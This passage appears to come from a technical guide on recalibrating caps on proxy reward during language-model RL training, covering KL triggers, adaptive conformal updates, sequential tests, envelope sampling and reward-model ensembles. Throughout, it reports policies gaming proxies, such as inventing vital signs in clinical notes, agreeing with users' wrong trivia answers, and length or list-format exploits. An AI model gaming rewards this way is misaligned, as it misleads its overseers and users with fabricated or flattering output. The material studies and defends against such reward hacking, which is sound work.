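A fixed interval works best when the policy changes at a steady rate. If the developer raises the learning rate or the policy suddenly starts earning reward in a new way, 100 steps may be too long. Instead, she can save a copy of the policy at each calibration, measure the current policy's KL divergence from it, and recalibrate when the divergence exceeds a limit. She has to run the saved copy on the current outputs, but she doesn't need expert grades to measure the divergence.

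The limit on the error also depends only on the divergence, so the developer doesn't have to know whether the updates point in random directions or the same one. She does need to measure the divergence from the last calibrated policy. Most training software logs the divergence from the initial policy, and that can stay constant while the policy changes a great deal.

Choosing the limit is harder. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, Pinsker's inequality required recalibration after only 0.009 nats, so a more useful limit has to come from data. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of how far a new policy may depart from one that users already consider safe before the failure rate exceeds a chosen level.

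Their method reuses grades from the safe policy. If an output is three times as probable under the new policy, its grade counts three times. For a safe policy $\pi_0$, a new policy $\pi_t$ and a loss $\ell$ that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\,\ell(x,y)\right].$$

The researchers limit the ratio to a value $\rho$, which they choose using the grades. They start near the safe policy and raise $\rho$ until the estimated failure rate, with an allowance for sampling error, becomes too high. The direction of the search matters because failures may become more common, then rarer, as $\rho$ rises. Someone who tried every value and picked the highest one that looked safe would tend to pick one whose estimated risk was too low by chance.

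A developer can use the same reweighting to check whether her old grades still apply. Suppose she graded 100 outputs from the early policy in the three-output example, of which 40 were output A, 58 were B and 2 were C. Under the later policy, C is 15 times as common and B about half as common. Reweighting the grades gives a mean true reward of 0.15, which is exactly right, so she detects the loss of true reward without grading any new outputs. But the estimate depends heavily on the two Cs. A random sample of 100 would contain no C about 13 percent of the time, and the estimate would then be about 0.3.

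Such uneven weights make old grades less informative. In this example, the 100 reweighted grades are worth about 20 new ones. More generally, if the logarithm of the ratio is roughly normally distributed across outputs, $n$ old grades are worth about $n\,e^{-2D}$ new ones at a divergence of $D$ nats. A limit of about 0.35 nats is a reasonable first choice because old grades keep about half their value at that divergence, compared with 14 percent at 1 nat and 2 percent at 2 nats. On long outputs, the policy may pass this limit within a few steps, and the developer may then have to accept a larger divergence and rely more on new checks.

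KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when the probability of a rare output changes a lot. A ratio limit of 2 implies a divergence of at most $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats, but a divergence below 0.69 nats doesn't imply that every ratio is below 2. The later policy has a divergence of only 0.61 nats from the early one, even though C has become 15 times as common. A developer who logs the divergence should also log the largest ratios and read some of the outputs that have them.

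Prinster and colleagues' method also assumes that only the policy changes. New prompts or a retrained proxy can make a cap wrong even if the divergence stays at zero, so either change should trigger recalibration immediately.

### Adjusting the cap after every check

Both of these schedules leave the cap unchanged between recalibrations, while a continuous update moves it after each grade. The update rule comes from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), which introduced a method for keeping prediction intervals reliable when the data change. The method widens the next interval when the true value falls outside the current one, and narrows it slightly when the value falls inside.

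They tested it on daily stock volatility, with intervals that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. A version with a fixed setting strayed far from that target, and its intervals missed Fannie Mae's volatility during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's deviations from the target stayed within normal random variation. The researchers examined 12 stocks and chose four for the main comparison because the fixed version clearly failed on them. They report that the adaptive version did well on all 12.

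Si and Wei (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets*, apply the rule during reinforcement learning. Their system recommends videos or films, and a threshold decides which items remain available to the policy. If the remaining set contains no good item, the check counts as a miss and the threshold rises to let more items through. After a hit, it falls slightly. In their notation, $e_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, $\alpha$ is the target miss rate and $\eta_t$ is the step size:

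$$\tau_{t+1}=\tau_t+\eta_t\,(e_t-\alpha).$$

For a cap $c$ on proxy reward, the sign is reversed, because a failure should make the limit stricter. A check fails if the expert's grade is below an acceptable level. With a step size $\gamma$,

$$c_{t+1}=c_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-e_t).$$

Let $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.05$. A failed check lowers the cap by $0.05\times0.9=0.045$, and a passed check raises it by $0.05\times0.1=0.005$. Nine passes cancel one failure, so the cap stays level when one check in ten fails. If the failure rate rose to 40 percent and stayed there, the cap would fall by an average of 0.015 per check, or 0.75 after 50 checks.

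A larger step size reacts faster, but it also makes the cap jump around when nothing has changed. Gibbs and Candès find that the step size should grow with the square root of the typical change in the ideal setting from one step to the next. Developers don't know that change in advance, so they can use this result to decide whether to raise or lower the step size, but not to calculate its value.

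### What the continuous update guarantees

Adding up all the changes to the cap gives a simple equation. If $F$ of the first $T$ checks fail, then

$$\frac{F}{T}=\alpha+\frac{c_1-c_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

Suppose 50 of 200 checks fail, or 25 percent. The cap then falls by 1.5, so the second term is $1.5/(0.05\times200)=0.15$, which equals the excess over the 10 percent target. The equation holds for any sequence of grades, even if the policy changes at every step. If the cap stays within a fixed range, the second term shrinks as $T$ grows, and the failure rate approaches 10 percent.

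The guarantee covers only the average failure rate over the checked outputs, so a long run of failures could still be followed by a long run of passes. It covers unchecked outputs only if the developer chooses the checks at random. It also depends on what counts as a failure. Si and Wei had a simulator judge whether the set contained a good item, and their guarantee covers only those judgements. If a developer had a cheap model grade the checks, the failure rate according to that model would approach 10 percent, but an expert might reject far more of the outputs.

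A failure rate of 10 percent also doesn't necessarily maximize true reward. The rule raises the cap whenever failures are rare, even if the cap has already passed the proxy point. The developer therefore still needs a full calibration to choose a sensible target.

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, state the condition that keeps the setting within range when it controls decisions instead of prediction intervals. There must be a safe setting at which the average loss falls to an acceptable level within $K$ checks, whatever happens. For a cap that starts at $c_1$ and has a safe value $c_{\text{safe}}$, their bound on the failure rate after $t$ checks becomes

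$$\alpha+\frac{(c_1-c_{\text{safe}})/\gamma+K}{t}.$$

Suppose the cap starts at 6, a cap of 4 would be safe, and the policy takes 50 checks' worth of training to respond. The extra term is $(40+50)/t$. After 900 checks, which would take an expert about 150 hours, the bound guarantees only that at most 20 percent of the checks have failed. The actual failure rate may be much lower, but the guarantee is weak for the number of grades a developer can usually afford.

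The experiments were simulations, including one in which a robot crossed an area full of pedestrians. The robot avoided collisions when the step size was large enough for it to adapt quickly, but hit people when the step size was near zero. A cap that moves too slowly to keep up with training would have a similar problem.

### When lowering the cap does not reduce failures

A cap may have no safe setting, unlike a prediction interval, which can always expand to include every possible value. In the three-output example, B and C both score 1. Lowering a per-output cap to 0.5 gives them both 0.5, so the reward still doesn't favor B. Failures continue and the cap keeps falling. At a constant failure rate of 30 percent, a cap of 6 would reach 0 after about 600 checks.

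An average cap is more likely to work, because training with a KL penalty or constraint can pull the policy back towards its starting point. If the cap equals the starting policy's mean score, the best policy under the constraint is the starting policy. That cap is safe only if the starting policy fails no more than 10 percent of its checks, and many models need training because they fail more often than that.

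This is a problem because failures are often common at low caps, rare near the proxy point, and common again above it. Suppose the starting policy fails 25 percent of its checks and the policy at the proxy point fails 5 percent. If the cap is slightly too high, the rule lowers it and failures become rarer, as intended. But a run of unlucky grades, or a slow response from the policy, could make the rule lower the cap too far. The failure rate would then rise above 10 percent because the policy is undertrained, and the rule would lower the cap even further.

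Setting a minimum value for the cap stops it from falling indefinitely, but it also removes the guarantee. Si and Wei note that their result needs the plain update, without limits on the threshold. A developer is still better off losing the guarantee than letting the cap keep falling, and she can do a full recalibration when the cap reaches the minimum. She should also measure the starting policy's failure rate before choosing $\alpha$, to avoid setting an impossible target.

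### Controllers that aim at a rate

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* adjusts thresholds continuously without checking the true reward. A single model alternates between answering prompts and writing the rubrics that score the answers. The method leaves a group of answers out of the policy update if the spread of their rewards is below a minimum, because rewards that similar are uninformative. One of its controllers adjusts this minimum, which starts at 0.03, to keep the share of omitted groups near 20 percent. If the recent share is 30 percent, which is half again as high as the target, the controller lowers the minimum by $0.003\times0.5=0.0015$.

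This resembles the continuous cap update, except that the correction depends on the size of the error and the target is a share of omitted groups instead of a failure rate. The controller could meet its target while the answers got worse. The controller keeps the thresholds within fixed limits and has no long-run guarantee about true reward, so it is best seen as a heuristic.

The experiments give some evidence for triggers over fixed schedules. The method stops training the policy and improves the rubrics when too many groups earn uniformly high rewards. Training with this trigger averaged 73.0 across eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for alternating between the two every 50 steps. Freezing all the thresholds at their initial values gave 72.1. The trigger responds to rewards that no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones, and the remedy is a new rubric, so the comparison is little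 direct evidence about caps.

The length of the policy phases is more suggestive. They averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second, so the rubrics stopped being informative sooner as the policy improved. A fixed interval that suited the first half would have been too long for the second. Updating too often also hurt performance. The average score fell to 71.4 when the researchers set much shorter target lengths for both phases.

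For a cap, a developer can combine the schedules by recalibrating when the policy has moved about 0.35 nats or when the best fixed interval has passed, whichever comes first. Between recalibrations, she has an expert grade 20 random outputs, which takes a little over three hours. If five or more fail, she should recalibrate without waiting for the schedule. That many failures would occur about 4 percent of the time if the true failure rate were still 10 percent, and about 95 percent of the time if it had risen to 40 percent.

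## Choosing which outputs to check and computing the new cap

A spot check of 20 outputs will usually catch a jump in the failure rate from 10 to 40 percent. Detecting smaller changes takes many more grades. The developer also has to decide which outputs to grade and how to turn the grades into a cap.

### How many checks a test needs

Suppose experts passed 80 percent of the outputs that scored near the cap when the developer set it. She wants to know whether the pass rate has since fallen. She accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall. If $p_0$ is the old pass rate and $p_1$ the lower one, she needs about

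$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

checks. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two error rates. Detecting a fall to 70 percent takes about 109 checks, or 18 hours of expert time at ten minutes each. Detecting a fall to 75 percent takes about 418 checks, or 70 hours.

These figures hold only if the original 80 percent is exact. If it is also an estimate, and the two batches are the same size, each batch needs about 231 checks to detect the larger fall and 861 to detect the smaller one.

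Using numerical grades instead of pass/fail reduces the number of checks needed. If grades follow a normal distribution, a fall in the pass rate from 80 to 70 percent means the average grade has dropped by 0.32 standard deviations. A test on the average needs about 62 checks to detect that drop, instead of 109.

For a per-output cap, only outputs that score near the cap are relevant. Proxy scoring takes very little compute, so the developer can sample and score 1,000 outputs, then send the expert only those near the cap. An average cap applies to the whole policy, so the developer needs to send a random sample of outputs, whatever their scores.

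### False alarms from repeated tests

With a limit of five failures, the chance of a false alarm rises from 4 percent for one spot check to 36 percent over ten. Raising the limit to seven lowers the chance over ten checks to about 2 percent, but each check then has a 75 percent chance of detecting a 40 percent failure rate, down from 95 percent.

Larger tests have the same problem. Twenty separate tests at the 5 percent level have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The developer could run each test at the 0.25 percent level instead, but each test would then need about 228 checks to detect a fall from 80 to 70 percent.

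A *sequential test* needs fewer checks on average because it can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Abraham Wald's version keeps a running total. Each grade adds the logarithm of its probability at a pass rate of 70 percent divided by its probability at 80 percent. A pass adds $\ln(0.7/0.8)\approx-0.134$ and a failure adds $\ln(0.3/0.2)\approx0.405$. The developer concludes that quality has fallen if the total reaches 2.77, and that it has not if the total drops to −1.56. The error rates are about the same as in the test with 109 checks, but the sequential test takes an average of about 52 checks if the pass rate is still 80 percent and 68 if it is 70 percent.

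To monitor a cap continuously, she can drop the lower limit and raise the alarm when the total reaches $\ln 20\approx3.0$. As long as the pass rate stays at 80 percent or above, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent, no matter how often she looks. But this test is slow to detect late changes. After 100 checks at the old pass rate, the total averages −2.6, and a fall to 70 percent then takes nearly 200 more checks to detect. Restarting the total at each recalibration limits this delay, but each restart adds another 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

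### Why random checks can miss an exploit

All these tests measure how common failures are now, but further training could make a rare exploit common. An exploit that makes up 1 percent of outputs lowers the pass rate by at most one percentage point, and 100 random checks miss it with probability 0.37. The developer would need 299 checks for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

In October 2026, *How to post-train on a surrogate* introduced *envelope sampling*, which chooses outputs for grading by how common training might make them. For each output, the method takes the highest probability under any policy that training might plausibly produce, then rescales these values to add up to 1.

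In the earlier example, suppose training could end with either the early policy (40 percent A, 58 percent B and 2 percent C) or the later one (40, 30 and 30 percent). The highest percentages for A, B and C are 40, 58 and 30, which add up to 128. Dividing each by 128 assigns about 31 percent of the checks to A, 45 percent to B and 23 percent to C. Sampling from the early policy alone would assign only 2 percent to C, the harmful output.

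The reason for taking the highest value is a bound on how much the trained policy can lose. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of graded outputs, $r$ the proxy after the developer has corrected it with the grades, and $\lambda$ the strength of the tilt. The policy's shortfall on the KL-penalized true reward, compared with training on the true reward itself, is at most

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,C(\rho)\,\mathrm{Var}_\rho(R-r).$$

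The variance measures the error that remains in the corrected proxy. The *coverage factor* $C(\rho)$ is the largest ratio between an output's probability under any plausible policy and its probability under $\rho$. In the example, the factor is 15 if the developer grades outputs from the early policy, because output C's probability could rise from 2 to 30 percent. If the developer grades outputs from the envelope instead, the factor is 1.28, and no other distribution gives a lower value.

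This guarantee depends on which policies count as plausible. The method assumes that the true reward and the corrected proxy both stay close to the current proxy, with limits on the variance and range of the difference. Developers typically can't verify this assumption. If the proxy is worse than the limits allow, training may produce an output that the envelope hardly covers.

### Sampling from the envelope

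Language models have too many possible outputs to list, so the method starts with a policy fully optimized against the current proxy. It draws outputs from that policy and rejects some of the common ones. With a suitable choice of limits, it accepts an output of probability $p$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+p\,(e^{\lambda S}-1)},$$

where $S$ limits the range of the proxy's error. If $e^{\lambda S}=10$, the method accepts an output that the policy writes half the time in 18 percent of cases, and one that it writes once in 1,000 attempts in 99 percent of cases.

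Any particular long text is extremely improbable, so unless $S$ is very large, envelope sampling accepts nearly everything and amounts to grading ordinary outputs from the optimized policy.

### Results of envelope sampling

In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical visits, and a larger model scored them for completeness. This proxy score rewarded notes that listed vital signs, even invented ones. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for the expert. Another model rewrote the proxy's scoring rubric after seeing eight graded notes, and the researchers then trained the note-writing model against the new rubric.

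With eight notes from the untrained model, the share of notes containing three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6 to 19.8 percent during training. With eight notes from the envelope, it fell to 1.0 percent. Average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.651 to 0.563 in the first case and rose slightly to 0.658 in the second. A difference within one pair of rewritten rubrics may explain these results. The rubric based on the envelope gave zero points for any invented set of numerical vital signs, while the other only warned against inventing measurements.

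In a second experiment, a model answered trivia questions after a user suggested a wrong answer, and the proxy rewarded agreement with the user. The untrained model was wrong 3.1 percent of the time, and optimizing the original proxy raised this to 37.7 percent. After 256 checks, the error rate was still above 33 percent when the checked outputs came from the untrained model, but 2.1 percent when they came from the envelope. Finding all 116 possible answers to label took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the untrained model. The researchers calculated the effect of training exactly instead of running the training, so this experiment isolates the effect of which outputs are checked.

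These comparisons exaggerate the likely benefit for a developer who recalibrates during training, because her current policy has already trained against the proxy and probably writes exploits more often than the untrained model did. The researchers also tested plain samples from the fully optimized policy. In the clinical task, after half as much training, severe fabrications appeared in 29 of 192 notes when the graded notes came from the untrained model, 1 when they came from the optimized policy and 4 when they came from the envelope. In the trivia task, the envelope did better, with an error of 2.1 percent against the optimized policy's 4.8 percent.

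The envelope mattered more in a simulation with four bad outputs that the proxy overrated by different amounts. The optimized policy mostly produced the most overrated one, so grading its outputs identified that one but missed the other three.

For most long outputs, the developer can get much of the benefit more simply by copying the current policy, training the copy further against the proxy under the cap she is considering, and grading some of the copy's outputs. These checks show what the next phase of training may produce, while random checks of the current policy show its present quality. She should keep the two sets of results separate, because the copy's average grade doesn't measure the current policy's pass rate. She can also pick outputs to check by looking for disagreement among reward models.

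### From grades to a cap

Suppose the developer has 100 random graded summaries from the current policy, 25 at each of four proxy scores:

| Proxy score | Average expert grade |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 5 |

She can read a per-output cap from the table. Grades rise up to a score of 7 and then fall, so the new cap is 7. Summaries scoring 7 and 9 would then earn equal rewards. If strong training removed all other summaries and left these two kinds equally common, the average grade would approach 6.5.

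An average cap takes more work because she has to predict how the average grade changes as training raises the average score. If training tilts the current policy towards high scores, she can multiply each graded summary's weight by $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is its proxy score, and recalculate both averages as $\lambda$ increases. At $\lambda=0$, the average score is 6 and the average grade is 5.25. The average grade peaks at about 5.7 when $\lambda\approx0.38$, where the average score is 7.6, so she sets the new average cap at 7.6.

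The slope of this curve has a simple form:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[R]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(R,r_P).$$

Raising the proxy score increases true reward as long as the two are positively correlated among the reweighted outputs, and their covariance is zero when true reward peaks.

At the peak, the 100 reweighted grades are about as informative as 63 fresh ones. If individual grades vary by 2 points within each group, each average in the table has a standard error of 0.4. This is accurate enough to show that summaries scoring 9 are worse than those scoring 7, but not to choose between caps of 7.4 and 7.8.

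### HedgeTune and SLOP

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same zero-slope condition in an algorithm called HedgeTune. HedgeTune sets how strongly to select by proxy score when sampling several outputs from an unchanged model. It finds the best $n$ for best-of-n sampling and the best $\lambda$ for a softer version that chooses high-scoring outputs more often but not always.

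Khalaf and colleagues call this a *one-time calibration*, which is reasonable for their methods because the model that writes the outputs never changes. A developer training a policy would have to repeat the calculation at each recalibration.

HedgeTune also relies on a theorem that average true reward has at most one peak or trough as optimization gets stronger. The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose outputs are worth 1 if their proxy score falls between the 40th and 70th percentiles or in the top 1 percent, and 0 otherwise. Average true reward rises from 0.31 with one sample to 0.35 with best-of-2, falls to 0.12 with best-of-10, then rises to 0.63 with best-of-100. The developer should therefore plot the whole curve instead of accepting the first point where the slope is zero.

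The experiments had far more gold scores than experts could provide. One used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with true scores the researchers constructed from the proxy. Another used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million in total, all scored by a gold reward model. These experiments show that the calculation can find the peak when data are plentiful, but not how well it works with 100 checks.

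*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends HedgeTune with a smaller calibration set. SLOP, or "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", is a weighted combination of scores from several models. Using 200 calibration questions, the algorithm adjusts the weights to maximize the gold reward of the chosen answers.

In one experiment, a model answered multiple-choice science questions with help from a proxy whose accuracy the researchers controlled. When the proxy was right less than about 40 percent of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, the algorithm gave it a negative weight. The HedgeTune version could only reduce the weight to zero. Similarly, if a developer finds a negative relation between proxy and grades at every score, no positive cap will make that proxy useful.

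In the other experiment, four language models scored up to 200 candidate answers to each school math problem, so 200 calibration problems required up to 40,000 gold checks. Each problem had a known numerical answer, so a program could do all the checks using 200 reference answers. An expert who spent ten minutes on each check would need more than three years of full-time work.

Choosing the answer with the highest calibrated score gave modest gains over simpler selection. When the weakest model wrote the candidates, this method reached 62.8 percent accuracy, compared with 59.4 percent for the best of the simpler best-of-n methods and 43.7 percent for the model on its own. With the strongest model, the simpler method did slightly better, at 84.5 percent against 84.3 percent.

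### Searching for a cap during training

Reweighting predicts the result of further training, and the alternative is to try several caps and measure the results. Moskovitz and colleagues found their first caps with a two-phase method that needed ten search runs, so they also tested a way to find both caps during a single run.

This version uses the *Nelder–Mead* algorithm, which searches for a maximum without calculating slopes. With two proxies, each candidate is a pair of caps, or a point on a plane. The search starts with three points that form a triangle. Training moves the policy's proxy scores to each pair of caps in turn, and the evaluation metric measures the result. The algorithm then replaces the worst point with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two.

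Suppose the worst pair is 0.44 for intent and 0.18 for METEOR, and the other two are (0.46, 0.20) and (0.45, 0.21). The midpoint of those two is (0.455, 0.205), so the next pair to try is (0.47, 0.23). If that pair is the best so far, the algorithm tries one further in the same direction. If it is still poor, the algorithm tries one closer to the middle, and if that also fails, it shrinks the triangle towards the best pair.

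The choice of starting triangle was important because random pairs often combined a very high score on one proxy with a very low score on the other, which the policy could not reach. The researchers instead made small random changes to the starting policy's scores. They also limited each candidate to 32,000 training steps, one eighth of the 256,000-step run. If the policy hadn't reached its target by then, the algorithm recorded the policy's evaluation score at that point.

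The single-run search performed well with less than a fifth of the steps needed by the two-phase method, which used about 1.4 million across its ten search runs and final run. One run of the single-run search settled on a local maximum of the surface fitted in the earlier experiments, while others found the highest point. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of achievable caps was small, so the starting triangle may already have contained a reasonable pair. In a test with a third proxy, the search also beat ordinary PPO with about one third of the training steps. That proxy was BLEU, a measure of word overlap that was already part of the evaluation score, which probably made the test easier.

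### The assumption behind stored evaluations

The search saves training time by reusing results. If the algorithm proposes a pair of caps that are both within 5 percent of those in a pair it has already reached, it returns the stored evaluation instead of training the policy back to those scores. This is valid only if caps do not go stale. The policy may have trained towards several other targets since, and could now reach the same two scores with different replies.

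The tolerance adds another error, because 5 percent of the intent cap is about a quarter of the range the fitted surface covered. Two caps that far apart could lead to noticeably different true rewards even if the policy had not drifted.

Turning off the stored evaluations would only partly solve the problem, because the algorithm compares each new candidate with points it evaluated earlier, and the best point can stay in the triangle for a long time without being evaluated again. An early pair with a high score could therefore keep attracting the search after its true reward had fallen. The developer can guard against this by regrading the best pair from time to time. The difference between the old and new scores also measures how stale that pair has become.

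Expert grading would make the search slow. If each candidate can use at most one eighth of a run's steps, a run that uses all its steps tests at least eight candidates. At 100 grades per candidate, that takes at least 800 grades, or about 133 hours. Even then, chance differences between average grades could easily make Nelder–Mead discard the wrong point. It is therefore better suited to a stand-in for true reward that is quick to compute, with experts checking the final caps.

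### What old checks are worth

An expert's grade for a particular text stays valid during training, but how often the policy writes similar texts changes. Reweighting old grades can correct for this after a small change in the policy, but it cannot account for kinds of output that the old policy never wrote.

Grades from an envelope stay useful longer because they already cover outputs that may become common. In the three-output example, 100 grades from the envelope are about as useful as 91 fresh ones for judging the later policy, while 100 grades from the early policy are about as useful as 20. This advantage depends on including the later policy among the plausible ones.

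When outputs are too long for reweighting, she can give old grades less weight according to their age. Suppose $n$ old grades have an average that is typically off by $b$ standard deviations of a single grade because the policy has drifted. If the error is equally likely to be in either direction, the old grades are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+nb^2}$$

fresh ones. Let $b$ be 0.1 after 100 steps and grow with the square root of time, as *C-GRPO* argues for its thresholds:

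| Age of grades | Value of 100 old grades | Value of 1,000 old grades |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 50 | 91 |
| 400 steps | 20 | 24 |
| 900 steps | 10 | 11 |

Recent grades are worth keeping at reduced weight, but a large archive of older ones adds little. If drift usually lowers true reward, the old grades also make a cap look safer than it is, so they should get even less weight.

Some calibrations do seem to last, but the evidence from *SetGRPO* (2026) gives little reason to keep old expert grades at full weight. *SetGRPO* sets thresholds for deciding which groups of responses to use in training, then keeps them fixed. It reports that the rule still held when rechecked at steps 0, 100, 250 and 500 on a 4-billion-parameter model. However, the method recalculates the quantities it compares with those thresholds from the current policy's gradients at every checkpoint. The test also used the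 same responses each time and did not measure true reward.

The developer should leave old grades out of any test for staleness, because mixing them with new ones would hide the change she is looking for. If the test finds no fall, she can combine both sets to estimate the cap more precisely. If it finds a fall, she should set the cap from new grades alone and keep the old failures as examples of what to look for. If the grading standard changes, she can't use the old grades until an expert regrades those outputs. If the prompts change, she can keep only the grades for prompts still in use.

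## Using reward-model ensembles to tighten the cap between checks

Expert checks are too slow to run at every training step, but reward models can score every output the policy writes. Reward models trained on the same comparisons learn to give similar scores to outputs like those in the data, but nothing in their training makes their scores similar on unfamiliar outputs. If the scores within an ensemble move further apart as the policy changes, a developer can lower the cap without waiting for new expert grades.

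### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose $J$ reward models give an output the scores $r_1,\dots,r_J$. Their mean is $\bar r$, and their variance is

$$s^2=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}(r_j-\bar r)^2 .$$

The *spread* is the standard deviation $s$ of the ensemble's rewards. The developer can train on the mean, the minimum, or the *penalized mean* $\bar r-\lambda s^2$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly disagreement is penalized. She can also train on the mean but give zero reward to any output whose spread exceeds a threshold.

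Suppose five reward models each score three outputs. A normal output scores 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. A disputed exploit takes advantage of an error in only the first model, so it scores 3.0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. A shared exploit takes advantage of an error in all five and scores 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, although an expert would call it worthless.

| Rule | Normal output | Disputed exploit | Shared exploit |
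|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Penalized mean, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.998 | 0.498 | 1.998 |
| Zero if the spread exceeds 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Every rule except the mean can separate the normal output from the disputed exploit, because the variance is 0.004 for the normal output and 1.004 for the exploit. None of the four rules detects the shared exploit, which scores about twice as high as the normal output under all of them.

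The minimum, the penalty and the threshold all require the models to score on the same scale. Training on comparisons doesn't ensure this, because it constrains only the differences between a model's scores, not their general level. If the first model scored every answer to this prompt 2 points higher, the variance of the normal output would rise from 0.004 to 0.64. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this with an extra training term that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. With the threshold rule, if ordinary outputs score around −3, a reward of zero is a bonus for disagreement, so the developer should use a low score instead or drop the output from the update.

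A single formula connects the mean, the minimum and the penalized mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the lowest scores but pays $\beta$ for every nat by which the weights depart from equal ones. The resulting reward is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{-r_j/\beta}\Big).$$

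This approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the minimum as $\beta$ nears zero. If the possible scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the penalized mean with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

For the disputed exploit at $\beta=1$, the exact formula gives 0.70 and the penalized mean gives 0.498. The penalized mean is lower because it is based on a normal distribution, which is symmetric, so one very high score implies that very low ones are also plausible. At $\beta=0.1$, the exact formula gives 0.50, but the penalized mean falls to −4.0, far below any of the five models' scores.

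Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ to the weight of the KL penalty in training, which would remove the need to tune $\lambda$. They add that the two need not be equal, and they report no training experiments. At a KL weight of 0.01, their default would make $\lambda=50$, hundreds of times larger than a value that worked in earlier experiments. They suspect that a freely tuned $\lambda$ compensates for spreads that don't match the models' real errors. If so, its best value depends on the outputs used to tune it.

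### The first test against a gold model

The main early evidence for ensembles comes from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues. They optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against ensembles of five reward models, each with 44 million parameters in most experiments, and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the true reward. The five models had the same training data and differed only in random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. In one version of the data, they reversed 25 percent of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human graders.

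In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three combined scores beat single reward models. They raised the final gold score by about 30 percent with clean labels and by up to about 75 percent with noisy ones. The minimum and the penalized mean showed no overoptimization, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy.

Ensembles gave less complete protection in 3,000 steps of PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the penalized mean reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, stopped it without visibly lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the gold score. Four or five models worked better than three, and most reasonable values of $\lambda$ gave similar results.

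Coste and colleagues also measured how disagreement among the models changed during training, which is the information required to move the cap. When the policy trained on the mean, the variance among the models almost tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones. When it trained on the penalized mean with $\lambda=0.1$ and noisy labels, the variance rose by only about 20 percent.

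The experiment's use of random label errors favored ensembles, because such errors have no pattern that all five models could learn. Human graders make systematic errors, such as preferring longer answers, and every model trained on their comparisons can learn the same preference.

### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes. From each copy they trained five reward models per task, for a total of 25 per size on each of three tasks: summarizing forum posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries consistent with a news article. The five members of a *finetune ensemble* all start from the same pretrained copy, while those of a *pretrain ensemble* each start from a different one.

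The reward models had nearly identical accuracy on familiar data. At the largest size, the 25 models for forum summaries averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet on the summary and assistant tasks, two models from different pretrained copies disagreed on the best of the same 16 outputs more than half the time. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's summaries also grew less alike, especially under a weak KL penalty. These results suggest that disagreement tends to rise as a policy moves away from familiar outputs.

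Pretrain ensembles gave the best results. When the largest reward models were used to select forum summaries, a bigger reward model scored the selected summary above the starting model's in 90 percent of cases with a pretrain ensemble, 87.3 percent with a finetune ensemble and 85.3 percent with a single model. Combining an ensemble's scores by mean, median or a more cautious rule usually made little difference. In reinforcement learning, the bigger model's scores sometimes fell as the reward used for training rose, most often with single models and least often with pretrain ensembles. A separate evaluator not trained on the preference data showed more of these declines, so the bigger model probably shared some of the ensembles' errors.

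The policies also learned exploits that worked on the whole ensemble. In the preference data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected assistant answers used a list format. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Forum summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, an easy way to avoid contradicting the article.

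Eisenstein and colleagues explain this with a known weakness of ensembles. The spread is informative for outputs near the boundary between good and bad, where small differences between models change how an output is classified. Far from the training data, all the models may wrongly extend the same pattern. If longer summaries were slightly better in the data, every model may give a high score to a summary of twice the usual length, and their agreement makes the score look reliable.

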